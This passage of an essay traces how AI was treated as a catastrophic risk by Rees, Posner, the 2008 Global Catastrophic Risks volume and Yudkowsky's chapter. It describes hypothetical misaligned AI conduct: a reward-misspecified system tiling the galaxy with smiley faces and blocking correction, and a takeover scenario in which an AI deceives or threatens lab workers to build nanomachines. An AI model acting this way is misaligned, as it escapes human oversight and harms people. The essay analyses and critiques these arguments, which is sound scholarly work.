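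Rees counted AI among the main new dangers. In *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park wrote that Rees's book focused primarily on hazards "such as bioengineered pathogens, out-of-control nanomachines, or superintelligent computers". Park goes on to discuss self-replicating nanomachines and the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but says nothing more about computers. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, likewise lists super-intelligent robots beside genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology, then reports that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most. Engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other threats. Rees had bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of bioengineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020, and he expected to win.

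Rees ranked machines lower mainly because of timing. According to Campbell (2003), Rees thought in *Our Final Century* that people should worry much more about technology that already existed or would probably exist within twenty years than about takeover by supercomputers or nanomachines, which belonged to a more remote future. He added that if the nearer disasters happened, technology would never advance far enough to cause the later ones.

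That comfort depends on the nearer disasters being very large. An epidemic that killed a million people would be horrifying, but it would hardly end computer research. Even without that comfort, it is reasonable to deal with pathogens first, because a danger twenty years away leaves less time to prepare than one fifty years away.

Timing also has to be weighed against the number of deaths. Park reports that Rees compared his extreme scenarios to Pascal's wager, in which one multiplies a very small probability by an enormous loss. Rees thought the million deaths he predicted were more likely than not, which gives at least 500,000 expected deaths. With about six billion people alive, a machine that killed everyone would match that figure at a probability of roughly 1 in 12,000. Expected deaths alone therefore do not put pathogens first. To rank superintelligence far below them by this measure,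 one would have to think it extremely unlikely ever to get out of control, or give less weight to distant deaths.

In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a newspaper article on the book's theme, Rees (2003) also warned that ordinary citizens might come to command the destructive capacity that only the leaders of nuclear powers had in the twentieth century. One "fanatic or weirdo" with the mentality of a virus writer would be enough. He mentions "cyber" threats and chip implants in people's brains, but no machine with aims of its own. Superintelligence did not fit this picture of a lone culprit well at the time. Hibbard, for one, expected that only governments and corporations could afford it. According to Turney, Rees suggested narrowing the gap between rich and poor and greatly increasing surveillance. Neither remedy would reduce the risk from Bostrom's well-meaning team.

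Rees and Bostrom were also estimating different risks. Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of getting through the century, and some reviewers took this as a forecast about human survival. King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, wrote that humankind had no more than a 50-50 chance of lasting another hundred years. Rees corrected that reading in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, saying that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war and thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. Most of his 50 percent therefore belongs under global catastrophic risk and is not directly comparable with Bostrom's 25 percent, which covers only permanent disasters. Much of Bostrom's interest in AI came from its power to make an outcome permanent, which matters little in an estimate of setbacks.

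In the same interview, Rees named information technology as a reason for optimism because it can improve people's lives without using more raw materials. He was talking about sustainability, and the interviewers did not ask about intelligent machines. Even so, Bostrom and Yudkowsky probably would not have called the field "benign" without adding a warning.

### Posner's four risks

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) is about how law and economics should deal with improbable but enormous disasters. According to Rosen's *Risky Business* (2004), Posner said he got the idea from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, in which humanity dies out in a world of bioterrorism and uncontrolled technology.

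Posner included AI in his longer list of dangers but not among those he examined closely. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, counts four of the latter, including asteroid impacts and a catastrophic chain reaction. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, also names abrupt climate change and pandemics caused by bioterrorists. The four cover a natural disaster, a laboratory accident, a side effect of industry and a deliberate attack. Superintelligence would arguably have been a better example of a laboratory accident than the chain reaction, since many people were trying to build intelligent machines and nobody was trying to start a chain reaction that would destroy the planet.

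The blurbs for Posner's *Catastrophe* give a rough idea of how the subject sounded in 2004. One, on the website of the bookseller Labyrinth Books, ends its list of possible extinction events with "even conquest by superintelligent robots". The "even" marks the robots as the item readers would find hardest to believe. Another, on Books.org, lists asteroids, global warming, nanomachines, smallpox and a particle accelerator, but no robots. Blurbs are advertising, and Posner may not have written either one. Still, "conquest" suggests the war against robots that Bostrom had dismissed in a footnote, rather than a machine that carries out a request too thoroughly.

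Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, called Posner's summary of civilization-threatening risks rather thorough and unbiased, but was disappointed that Posner "gave little attention to the risks of AI". Posner later contributed a chapter to the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

### How far other authors accepted AI as a danger

By 2004, several writers who were not transhumanists had listed intelligent machines as a possible cause of catastrophe. Leslie did so in 1996 and Joy in 2000, followed by Rees, a leading astronomer, and Posner, a judge. Beard and Torres class Rees with the "concerned scientists", a tradition that began with physicists worried about nuclear weapons, and treat AI as one of several threats that scientists had identified by the early 2000s.

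The two camps overlapped somewhat. Rees wrote in his article that the next few generations could foreclose life's "human and posthuman future", which is close to Bostrom's idea of lost potential. But he seems to have distanced himself from the enthusiasts. A hostile note on the book, Fourmilab's *Our Final Hour* (2003), complains that Rees labels Kurzweil a "guru" while introducing Joy respectfully as a co-founder of Sun Microsystems.

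AI was accepted as an entry on the list of risks, but little more. Readers still had to turn to Bostrom or Yudkowsky to learn how a superintelligence might go wrong, and reviewers could leave AI out without seeming to miss anything important. King's review of Rees covers biological terror and nanomachines, and Universe Today's *Book Review* covers environmental disaster, bioterrorism and physics experiments, but neither mentions AI. Rees gave AI more prominence later. His article *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015) was devoted to it and ran under a warning that an explosion in AI was carrying humanity towards a post-human future.

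## The place of AI in the 2008 volume Global Catastrophic Risks

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), published by Oxford University Press, includes work by both transhumanists and established academics. Rees wrote the foreword, Posner wrote a chapter on public policy, and Hanson wrote one on social collapse. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters, one on cognitive biases and one on AI. The editors thank Leslie for stimulating their interest in extreme risk, and Joy for useful discussions.

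AI now had its own chapter in the same book as climate change and nuclear war. At 38 pages, it is the second longest, after the one on nuclear terrorism, though the editors warn against judging how serious a risk is by its page count. Rees was more reserved in his foreword, which has only a few sentences on AI. He repeats Good's idea that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people ever need to make. He advises readers to keep their minds open, "or at least ajar", to ideas that seem close to science fiction, but does not say what might go wrong with AI.

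### The threshold and the four parts

The editors define "global catastrophic risk" loosely. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would be too small to qualify. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if part of the world escaped. The editors leave everything in between undecided. Humanity has already lived through many global catastrophes by this definition, including the Black Death, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

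Existential risks are an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. The editors show this by adding a row to Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity for harm to all future generations. They also suggest two more extreme categories. "Cosmic" harm would destroy the potential for intelligent life throughout the part of the universe we could ever affect. "Hellish" harm is worse than death, such as permanent, extreme forms of slavery and mind control. The 2002 scheme put a machine that tormented people forever in the same class as one that confined them in comfort, and the new diagram would separate the two. The editors do not connect either category with AI, although a machine that turned everything within reach into paperclip factories would be a good example of cosmic harm.

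The diagram does not determine the order of the book, which has an introduction and four parts:

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 8 | The far future of the universe, evolution, beliefs about the end of the world, cognitive biases, observation selection effects, systems analysis, insurance, public policy |
| Risks from nature | 3 | Supervolcanoes; comets and asteroids; supernovae and other hazards from space |
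| Risks from unintended consequences | 5 | Climate change; pandemics; AI; physics experiments; social collapse |
| Risks from hostile acts | 5 | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

The editors say this division is "for convenience only" and often fairly arbitrary. Earthquakes, for example, are natural, but they would do little damage if everyone lived in tents. Pandemics are in the third part because germs evolve and spread in ways that depend heavily on human civilization. The editors do not explain why AI is also in that part.

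*Global Catastrophic Risks* describes AI as neither an ongoing nor an imminent risk, and acknowledges that it is more controversial than pandemics. But it suggests that machines with more general intelligence than humans may be the main challenge to humanity's future in the long run. It classes AI, nanotechnology and totalitarianism as potentially existential risks, and predicts that they will become more prominent after the next decade or so. Like Bostrom in 2002, it says that a friendly superintelligence could remove many of the other dangers.

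### What the classification leaves out

Yudkowsky's chapter is about well-meaning people who build a disastrous machine, so it belongs under unintended consequences. But the volume gives each new technology only one chapter, in one part, so a reader going by the table of contents would conclude that the risk from nanotechnology is its use as a weapon and the risk from AI is an accident. In 2002, Bostrom had listed nanotechnology twice, once for deliberate misuse and once for accident.

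Neither conclusion is well supported. The nanotechnology chapter, by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also covers lost jobs and well-meant engineering projects that wreck the climate. It is probably listed under hostile acts because Phoenix and Treder consider war and dictatorship the greatest near-term threats. An AI chapter about military uses could have been placed there too.

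Three AI dangers have no chapter of their own in the volume. Deliberate misuse, such as a group building a superintelligence in order to rule, would clearly belong under hostile acts. A race between AI projects is harder to place, because the rivals compete on purpose but none of them wants a catastrophe. The slow displacement of people by machines would fit well under unintended consequences, so the classification does not explain why it has no chapter.

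### Arms races and displacement in the nanotechnology chapter

Phoenix and Treder's account of molecular manufacturing covers much of what a chapter on an AI race might have contained. They imagine nanofactories, automated machines that build products molecule by molecule, including weapons and more nanofactories. They argue that the resulting arms race would be less stable than the Cold War, in which the two main players were roughly balanced. Many countries could join because the technology would be cheap and easy to hide. Military advantages would shift quickly, which would tempt whoever was ahead to strike first. Countries that could make everything at home would also trade less and so have less reason to keep the peace.

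Phoenix and Treder do not extend this argument to competing AI projects. Some of it would apply to them, especially the temptation to act on a temporary lead, but the part about low cost would not if Hibbard was right that the most powerful machines would be very expensive.

They also come close to describing displacement. Nanofactories and cheap robots could take over almost all jobs in manufacturing, mining and transport, and many in services, even without major advances in AI. Society might adapt if this happened slowly, but a rapid change would make many people "economically superfluous" and therefore easier to oppress. Kaczynski's scenario also has an elite that no longer needs other people.

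Phoenix and Treder devote one paragraph to greater-than-human intelligence. They worry that people who enhanced their own minds might keep their competitive drives, like the selfish upload in Bostrom's 2002 paper. They think fully artificial minds could pose similar problems, and refer readers to Yudkowsky on the danger of badly chosen goals.

The physicist Frank Wilczek also mentions intelligent machines briefly, in a chapter mostly about particle accelerators. He thinks robots could become "formidable antagonists" as they grow more independent and their goals become broader and more abstract. He finds the danger especially evident in military robots. This is partly a point about weapons, but the volume places it under unintended consequences.

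### Totalitarianism and the first superintelligence

The book mentions Bostrom's 2002 scenario of rule through the first superintelligence in a footnote to the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism.

Caplan argues that totalitarian states have had two weaknesses. A new leader may turn out to be a reformer, as Gorbachev did, and people can see that life is better in freer countries. Brain scans, genetic screening or longer lifespans for dictators might remove the first weakness, and a world government would remove the second. Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall.

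Caplan's footnote responds to a 2006 paper in which Bostrom suggested that a country or bloc of countries might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan finds this highly implausible because, with modern communications, nobody could keep the breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

Caplan's objection that secrets leak is stronger if progress is gradual and rivals have time to catch up. Phoenix and Treder, in the same part of the book, think that a lead of a few months in nanotechnology could be decisive. If Yudkowsky was right that superintelligence might arise very suddenly, a secret that leaked after a year could also leak too late for rivals to catch up.

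Caplan's main recommendation, that the world keep many competing governments, also conflicts with Bostrom's hope for a singleton. Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the excuse for uniting those governments. In the introduction, Bostrom and Ćirković reply that people can favour stronger global governance and still take this danger seriously. Their reply is reasonable, but it does not settle whether a singleton would be safer than the competition it was meant to end.

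### Why Hanson's chapter leaves AI out

Hanson's chapter does not mention AI, or even the uploads he had written about in 1994. He is interested in disasters that come in many sizes. For several kinds, the probability that an event is more severe than s follows a power law:

P(S > s) = k s⁻ᵃ

The exponent a measures how quickly large events become rare. Under this law, each doubling of severity multiplies the expected harm by 2¹⁻ᵃ. For deaths in floods, a is 1.35, so larger floods contribute less and less to the total. For deaths in war, a is 0.41, so each doubling raises expected deaths by about 50 percent. If the pattern holds for very large wars, most of the expected deaths come from the largest ones.

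Hanson thinks social collapse would kill more people in such disasters than the initial shock would. He suggests stocking refuges, perhaps deep in a mine, so that around a hundred people could start again as hunter-gatherers.

The editors say that Hanson's argument does not apply to superintelligence as Yudkowsky describes it, because people would probably be "either completely safe or altogether doomed". A refuge in a mine would give little protection against a machine that would use the mine itself as raw material. But less capable systems could do damage on any scale. One of Leslie's three dangers from computers was a catastrophic breakdown of information systems, and Hanson says that a long failure of electricity, water or communications could make everything else fail too. An ordinary software failure could therefore cause the kind of collapse Hanson describes, but nobody in the book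 makes this connection.

### Why Bostrom changed the principle of sorting

The 2008 volume made intent one of its main divisions and dropped Bostrom's outcome classes. The editors do not explain why, but their aims suggest several possible reasons.

Probably the most important difference between *Global Catastrophic Risks* and Bostrom's earlier taxonomy is that the book covers a wider subject. The taxonomy's bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers are all permanent, so they exclude the Spanish flu. The editors write that they did not limit the book to existential risk because they wanted to lay a broader foundation for thinking about big risks in general.

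A book by specialists also needs one subject per chapter, and experts specialize in subjects such as asteroids, not in classes such as "shrieks". If the editors had kept the old classes, they would have had to divide AI among several parts of the book.

The new division also requires less agreement about values. Readers can recognise an accident without knowing what makes a future desirable, but they need to know this to recognise a shriek. The editors concede that controversial questions of value determine how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser one. Avoiding those questions probably made the book more acceptable to people who did not share Bostrom's transhumanism. The drawback was that AI now appeared in only one place, down from seven in the 2002 paper.

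### The Oxford survey of July 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute (2008), where Bostrom worked, scheduled the book launch for the first evening of a conference in Oxford that ran from 17 to 20 July. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), a notice of the event, it brought together scholars from many disciplines. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal survey of the participants, who gave their best guesses at the probability of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

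| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
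| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, although participants thought most of the other dangers were more likely than AI to kill a million people. AI was the only cause with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction, which fits the editors' view that a superintelligence would leave little middle ground. For natural pandemics, by contrast, the median estimate for extinction was less than a thousandth of the estimate for a million deaths.

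The survey had separate questions for nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, and the median probability of extinction was ten times higher for weapons. It had only one question on AI, so the 5 percent could include accidents, deliberate misuse and anything else a participant had in mind. The question also covered only deaths, which excluded an AI that ruled over living people forever, though several participants suggested a totalitarian world government as an additional risk.

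Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they do not say how many people responded. People who attend a conference on catastrophe probably think one is more likely than most people do. The survey is better evidence of what this group worried about than of the true probabilities.

Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding emerging technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Others proposed crash programmes to understand the risks and make sure that the technologies ended up in the right hands. Such programmes could start a race if several governments ran them and disagreed about whose hands were right.

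## Technical and philosophical failure in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) distinguishes two ways well-meaning people could build a disastrous machine. In a draft dated 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

Few people would knowingly press a button that destroyed the world, so Yudkowsky worries about people who are wrong about what the button does. He thinks the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Nobody can estimate the risk from past events, the way they can for asteroids, or rule it out with a well-confirmed theory, the way they can for physics experiments. He thinks this makes AI more worrying, because many biases get worse when information is sparse.

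### Why human motives are a poor guide

People tend to predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place. Yudkowsky explains that this works with other humans because their minds are built alike. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. Only 1 person in 1,024 would have the full set, so natural selection cannot build such an organ unless the genes are already nearly universal. The same holds for complex mental traits, which is why people in every known culture feel anger, fear and joy and show them with the same facial expressions. An AI did not evolve this way and need not share any of these traits.

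People anthropomorphize even when they know better. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. When they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth, and made the same error to a lesser degree.

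Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a huge map, with humans in a tiny circle. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He prefers to think of an AI as an optimization process, a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". Natural selection is also an optimization process, although it has no mind. The designer of a Toyota Corolla is another, since almost every other arrangement of the same atoms would not drive.

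People can often predict where an optimization process will end up without predicting its steps. For example, a visitor whose friend is taking them to the airport through a strange city cannot guess each turn, but can be confident that they will get there. The important property of an AI is therefore its target, the region of possible futures it steers towards.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's ability to do something does not show that it will, whether the prediction is hopeful, such as curing diseases, or frightening, such as wiping out humanity. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He says the task is to choose a particular design that someone can justifiably claim will have good effects, just as engineers can design a bridge to hold a 30-ton truck even though they cannot say whether an arbitrary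 structure would hold one.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to fear most possible minds even if nobody can generalise about them. He argues that an AI able to rearrange matter on a large scale will kill people unless its target takes them into account. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he writes, but it can use your atoms for something else. He ascribes no human motive to the machine, but he does assume that more matter would serve its target. That need not be true of, say, an AI whose only target is to keep one room at a steady temperature. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that even a tiny gain would be reason enough to take the matter, but that requires an AI that pursues its target without limit.

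### Philosophical failure and the example of communism

Yudkowsky sorts failures of attempts at Friendly AI into two "informal fuzzy categories". In a philosophical failure, the builders try to build the wrong thing, so they would help nobody even if they succeeded. In a technical failure, the system does not work the way its builders think it does.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI built to bring about communism. Many honest and intelligent people supported communism in the late nineteenth century because they expected it to bring shorter hours, greater wealth and happier lives, and they had no Soviet Union to learn from. Programmers today might feel the same about libertarianism or some other favourite system and build an AI to establish it. Yudkowsky argues that people need not be evil or unusually stupid to cause a catastrophe.

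Yudkowsky divides the choice of communism into a belief about its results and a judgment that those results would be good. A capable AI could correct the belief. A general AI built before Copernicus could have stopped believing that the Sun orbits the Earth, provided its programmers understood inference better than astronomy. But programmers who make communism itself the goal give the machine a fixed decision without the reasons for it. The machine may learn that communism makes people miserable and still have no reason to stop pursuing it. In the terms of the 2001 document, its programmers have turned a subgoal into a supergoal.

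Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is less philosophical than the label suggests. The idealists reasonably wanted people to be happy, but they were wrong about the facts. Yudkowsky himself blames the failure on a lack of technical knowledge, since a programmer who understood decision theory would probably not be tempted to make this mistake. The false utopia in Bostrom's 2003 paper is a clearer case of philosophical failure. Its builders get the world they wanted and do not see what is missing from it, so better predictions would not have prevented their mistake.

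### Tanks, smiling faces and technical failure

Yudkowsky introduces technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. The Pentagon soon returned it, complaining that it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather rather than the tanks.

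Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report and warned that the story might be apocryphal. Gwern (2011) later called it an urban legend in the title of an essay. The story is therefore an illustration, not evidence, but the error it describes can occur whenever all the examples share a feature that nobody noticed. Testing on photographs held back from training does not reveal the error if they share that feature too.

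The chapter's main target is Hibbard's 2001 proposal to make intelligent machines feel unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the results into more powerful machines as basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded those machines and unhappiness punished them.

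Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the system put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. A superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

The system could pass every test before that happened. While the AI is weak, it may be able to produce smiles only by doing useful things for people, as its makers intended. Once it has its own advanced manufacturing, it can satisfy the same goal far more fully by making tiny pictures that the recogniser accepts as smiles. By then the AI may be clever enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

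As in the imaginary conversations of 2001, knowing what its makers meant would not give the machine a reason to act on it. Yudkowsky adds that the AI does not review its code from outside, because the code is the AI. Programmers would have to write an AI that cared about their intentions, and they could get that wrong too.

### Hibbard's objection about reinforcement learning

Hibbard read a draft and objected to this use of his work. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to earn rewards, is a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Yudkowsky makes much the same separation when he discusses goals. Hibbard added that even simple networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

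Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, since the AI in his example is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a drawing from a person. Hibbard attributed this contradiction to a preference for "drama over reason".

In a mailing-list reply of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that the chapter singled him out because he had published his. He also argued that the problem was general to learning from labelled examples and rewards, the approach Hibbard proposed, although one could always appeal to a different algorithm that somehow lacked it. Hibbard answered the next day that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks.

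The charge of contradiction fails because an AI can have one part that assigns rewards and another that models the world. The second part may correctly distinguish a smiley face from a person, but this makes no difference if the first part still rewards the smiley face. Hibbard's own separation of motives from means allows for such a machine.

His other complaint is fairer. A system that passes its tests may have learned the wrong thing, but the tank story does not show how often this happens or whether better training could make it rare. Yudkowsky must also assume that a superintelligence would search hard enough to find any remaining error. That is plausible for a machine that looks for the easiest way to earn its reward, but an anecdote cannot establish it.

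By the time of the exchange, Hibbard had replaced the 2001 proposal with a two-layer one. People's expressions of agreement would train the AI to recognise happiness, and recognised happiness would train its behaviour. People could then correct a bad recogniser as long as their agreement was freely given. But a sufficiently powerful AI could obtain expressions of agreement by flattery or force, so training on agreement faces the same difficulty as training on happiness.

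### Can one AI fail in both ways?

Yudkowsky says that the two failures are not mutually exclusive, and a variation on the smiling faces example shows how they can combine. A team decides that a good world is one in which people feel as much pleasure as possible. It trains a recogniser on photographs of people enjoying themselves, but the recogniser learns the shape of a smile, so the AI covers the galaxy with smiley faces.

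In a second version, the engineers find the fault in time and build a recogniser that detects only real pleasure in living people. This AI keeps everyone permanently drugged. The team has fixed the technical failure but not the philosophical one, which was there from the start. Choosing a better goal would not have been enough either if the team had still trained the AI on photographs of smiles, because the AI would still have filled the galaxy with faces.

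| | The system does what its builders think | It does something else |
|---|---|---|
| The builders chose a good goal | Success | Technical failure |
| The builders chose a bad goal | Philosophical failure | Both |

Adding up probabilities, as Bostrom suggested, counts the overlap twice. If technical and philosophical failure each have a 30 percent chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 51 percent, not 60.

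The border also depends on how one describes the builders' intention. Hibbard wanted people to be happy and used expressions only to detect happiness, so an AI that makes pictures of smiles does not do what he meant. But if a critic describes the project as "building a machine that maximises smiles", the machine works as designed and its goal was wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that the border is thin, because people often need deep technical understanding to work out what they want.

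The two types cover nearly every way an attempt at Friendly AI could fail through the builders' own fault. If the system works as they think it does and they chose a good goal, the remaining causes of failure are mostly bad luck, sabotage or a rival's machine. For example, an AI with excellent goals might take a justified gamble and lose, or a thief might alter its goals after the builders had done everything right.

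However, many dangerous projects would not be attempts at Friendly AI. The chapter describes people who build an AI without caring much what it does, because they don't think it could be powerful enough to hurt them. The categories of technical and philosophical failure also don't cover a ruler who builds a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, since the machine works properly and the ruler gets what he wanted.

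### The intelligence explosion and the first nuclear reactor

Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In 2006, the common reply was that AI research moved very slowly. Yudkowsky responded with the history of the nuclear chain reaction.

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Whether the reaction would sustain itself depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December 1942, with neutron-absorbing rods in place to hold the reaction back. The next day Fermi had the last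 rod pulled out a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another foot and announced that this time the radiation would keep rising.

According to Yudkowsky, k was then 1.0006. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, during which the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, or fourteen times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. The growth was slow enough to control only because a few neutrons emerge seconds after the fission that causes them. Without that delay, the intensity would have doubled about every tenth of a second at the same k, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than two seconds. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the margin between a useful reactor and an explosion at about 0.65 percent.

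Yudkowsky argues that the speed of AI research does not predict the speed of a finished AI, just as years of physics research did not predict the speed of a nuclear reaction. He also argues that slow, steady work can have a sudden result. For example, if each self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, a single improvement starts a chain of about 1,700 in total before dying out, but at 1.0006 the chain can continue without limit.

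He gives other reasons to expect a jump. Natural selection acted on our ancestors at a fairly steady pace, yet they went from living in caves to building skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. An AI project could also jump ahead if a promising demonstration attracted $100 million and the project bought a thousand times as much computing power. And people may fail to see an AI coming because they regard everything below human ability as "dumb", although the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and either of them.

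The reactor shows that a sudden jump is possible, but its k stays the same from one generation of neutrons to the next unless someone changes the reactor. A program's k may start above 1 and then fall below it as the easy improvements run out and the remaining ones get harder. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* allows for this, saying that the issue depends on how much a mind gains by reinvesting its abilities in better hardware and designs.

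Yudkowsky admits in the chapter that he cannot make a precise calculation, but as in 2001, he thinks sharp jumps are likely and that it is cautious to assume them.

### Molecular nanotechnology in about a week

Yudkowsky argues that a very fast mind could be dangerous even if it could at first affect the world only at the speed of human hands. He calculates that the laws of physics allow a brain a million times faster than ours, which would experience a year in 31 seconds and a thousand years in eight and a half hours. Its first aim would be to find a faster way to act on the world. Molecular nanotechnology would provide one, because molecular machines can work extremely fast and copy themselves.

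In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI learns to predict how chains of amino acids fold into proteins, which lets it design proteins for particular jobs. It emails orders for the matching DNA to commercial laboratories, then pays, threatens or deceives someone to get them to mix what arrives. The proteins form a primitive machine that can take instructions and build a better one. He guesses that this would take about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem, and that the week would feel like more than 19,000 years to the AI.

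The AI would not need robot armies, because it could rearrange the solar system before anyone organised a response. Yudkowsky stresses that he came up with this route himself and that a superintelligence might find a better one.

The estimate is weak because thinking faster shortens the time between experiments but does not speed up chemical reactions or deliveries. If the first proteins did not behave as predicted, the AI would have to order more and wait again, and ten failed rounds would turn a week into months. The AI could avoid these delays only by working out nearly everything in advance.

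In September 2008 Peter, who had faulted Posner for neglecting AI, reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks* on the Bayesian Investor Blog. He called the AI chapter probably the most important in the book, but found some of its claims about the speed of a takeover implausible. He also thought the argument did not depend on those claims, because it requires only that the first AI have an important advantage over later ones.

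### Hanson's case of Douglas Engelbart

Hanson questioned that advantage two months later in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" refers to an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.

Hanson began with tools that help improve other tools. Sometimes a set of tools improves together very quickly, but such bursts usually end. He counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy. He then imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve its tools in private, use them to make better ones, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

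His test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If a small team with a head start could ever take over the world by improving its own tools, this one seemed well placed. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive.

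Hanson thought Engelbart had missed more than a few key ideas. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to manage without such a community.

Hanson also listed factors that make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. A lead grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, and shrinks if information leaks to competitors or if competitors share standards. One form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, whereas the inventors of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over their rivals. Hanson attributed this mainly to information having come to leak more easily, which he took as a good sign for the future. Caplan made a similar point about secrets in the 2008 volume.

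Yudkowsky replied in the comments that farming and industry were the wrong comparisons. He asked what distinguished Engelbart from two earlier cases in which a newcomer had taken over the world, one of which he said was the rise of human brains. His explanation was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. He applied this to Engelbart in the title of a later post, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Better software helped Engelbart's team write software but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be changing the designer.

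Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would accumulate more advantage than human teams with tools. The disagreement is partly about which past events resemble the future, and a handful of cases cannot settle that. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about people with better tools, though only weak evidence about a machine that rewrites itself. But Hanson's point about small improvements applies to both. If intelligence is a collection of thousands of separate tricks, an AI that can improve itself still has to find them, and others can copy any that become known.

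If Hanson was right, both types of failure could still happen but would be easier to survive. A recogniser that confused smiles with happiness might cause trouble while its owner could still switch it off, and competitors could learn from the accident.

### Strategies that need everyone and strategies that need one group

The speed of takeoff also affects how many people have to cooperate. Yudkowsky divides strategies into unanimous ones, which a single defector can ruin, majoritarian ones, which need most people in some large group, and local ones, which need only a concentration of talent and money. He regards unanimous strategies as unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies can work but may take decades. For a local strategy, raising $100 million is difficult, but much easier than changing world politics.

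Which kind is available depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do.

| What an unFriendly AI could do | What Friendly AIs could do | Who has to succeed |
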